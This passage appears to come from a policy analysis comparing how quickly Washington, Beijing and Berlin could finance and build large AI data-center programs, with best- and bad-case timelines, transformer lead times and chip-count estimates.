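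In the best case, Beijing approves extra bonds in five days, as it did in 2023, and the policy banks take a month to invest, as they did in 2025. This excludes the preparation before a formal proposal, which took nearly three months in 2023. In the bad case, leaders take five months to launch the program and then send the money through a fund like the national AI fund.

In the best case, Germany would have to amend its constitution and then wait for a budget, as it did in 2025. Funding for military AI could be faster because it no longer needs a two-thirds majority. In the bad case, Germany would share the program with its European partners, and it would move as slowly as the gigafactories have.

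If everything went well, Washington and Beijing could make their first payments within days of each other. But a decision could be delayed longer in Washington, because more people there can block it.

A new data center would still start working long after the first payment. If Washington ordered a transformer for the site on day 8, it would arrive around day 900, given the average wait. Paying cloud companies to install the chips would be faster, as it was in South Korea, but South Korea's purchase was a fourteenth as large relative to its economy.

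The Chinese government's money would pay for about 33 sites like Huawei's in Horinger, at that site's estimated cost. Together they would hold 3.7 million chips, four times as many Ascend 910C chips as Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The German government could afford nine or ten gigafactories with about a million chips in total, but it would have to buy those chips from American companies that already struggled to meet demand.
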